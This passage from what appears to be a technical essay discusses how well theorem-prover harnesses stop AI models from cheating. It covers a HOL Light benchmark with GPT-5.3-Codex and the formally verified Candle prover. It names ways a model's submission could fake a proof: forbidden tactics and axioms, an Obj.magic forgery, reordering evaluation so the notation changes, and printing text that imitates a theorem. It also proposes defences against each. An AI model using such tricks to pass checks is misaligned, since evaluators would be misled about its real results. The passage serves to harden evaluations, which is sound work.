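GPT-5.3-Codex solved 4.4% of the problems at medium effort and 5.3% (about 121) at high effort. It had one attempt per problem and no shell access, so it couldn't test a proof and correct it. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, and these scores are a poor guide to what a current agent could do. Rao and colleagues told the model not to use `CHEAT_TAC` or `new_axiom` but don't report how many submissions got the verdict CHEATING.

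These checks are better than those of most published Isabelle systems. They seem adequate for testing a model that wasn't trained in this environment, but they wouldn't be enough for reinforcement learning. The benchmark lets a model define auxiliary lemmas inside its expression, so even a single expression can contain a lot of ordinary OCaml. Code that used `Obj.magic` to forge a theorem would add no axiom, so a check for new axioms wouldn't catch it.

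A safer harness would check the parsed expression and permit only approved tactics, theorem names and formulas. Many legitimate proofs would still pass, such as `REPEAT GEN_TAC THEN WORD_BITWISE_TAC`, which solves one of the benchmark's problems about logical operations on machine words. The harness should also parse the target statement before evaluating the submission. OCaml doesn't specify the order in which it evaluates a call's arguments, so a submission might otherwise change HOL Light's notation before HOL Light parses the target.

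As in Isabelle, comparing printed statements isn't a safe substitute. Rao and colleagues printed each statement with all its types to try to disguise the problems, in case models had memorised them. This worked for only about 70% of the problems, because HOL Light can't always parse its own printed output correctly.

### Candle

Candle is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a dialect of ML with a formally verified compiler. It closes the soundness gap between HOL Light's kernel and the language that runs it. Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for people who care about soundness. Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's developers, later published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

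*A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes the three parts of Candle's correctness proof, which the developers carried out in HOL4. The first shows that user code can't create false theorems as long as it doesn't directly use the kernel's protected constructors or its private output channel. The second shows that Candle's interactive prompt enforces these restrictions on everything a user types, and that the prompt can't crash in a way that would invalidate the proof. The third uses the compiler's correctness to extend the result to the machine code the processor runs.

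The final theorem is about output, because a harness can't look inside a running program to see which values are theorems. Let Γ be a context, meaning a list of the types, constants, definitions and axioms in force. If Candle sends a text t to the kernel's private channel, then

there are a context Γ and a theorem φ such that φ follows from Γ by the rules of higher-order logic, and t is the printed form of Γ and φ.

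The printed form is hard to read but unambiguous, so a program can recover both Γ and φ from it. Candle's guarantee covers the tricks with OCaml's type system, which have no counterpart in code that Candle's prompt accepts. *Candle* (2025), the journal version, states the same guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't cover Candle's ordinary output, where a user can print any text, including text that looks like a theorem. A harness therefore has to read the private channel. But according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the function that prints to this channel, `Kernel.print_thm`, writes to standard output by default. Real theorems and imitations then appear in the same stream, and to separate them the experimenter has to edit a C function and rebuild CakeML.

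The harness also has to compare φ with the target and Γ with its own list of definitions and axioms, because Candle will correctly print whatever theorem the model proved. The guarantee assumes that the computer has loaded the right machine code and behaves as Candle's developers modeled it. Candle may stop early if it runs out of memory, and the harness should count that as a failure.

HOL Light proofs don't always run in Candle without changes. In 2022 Abrahamsson reported that Candle could run most of HOL Light's startup files and many of its library files, but CakeML lacked some OCaml features that other files needed. A research group could train a model in HOL Light and recheck the accepted proofs in Candle, after confirming that the libraries it needs work there.

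Candle can also compute quickly without an oracle like the one behind Isabelle's `eval`. In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025), Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues added a function for fast computation to Candle's kernel and extended the kernel's correctness proof to cover it. They then copied the function into HOL4's kernel with minor changes. The Candle version requires no additional trust, but HOL4 users have to trust the copy and the Standard ML system that runs it.
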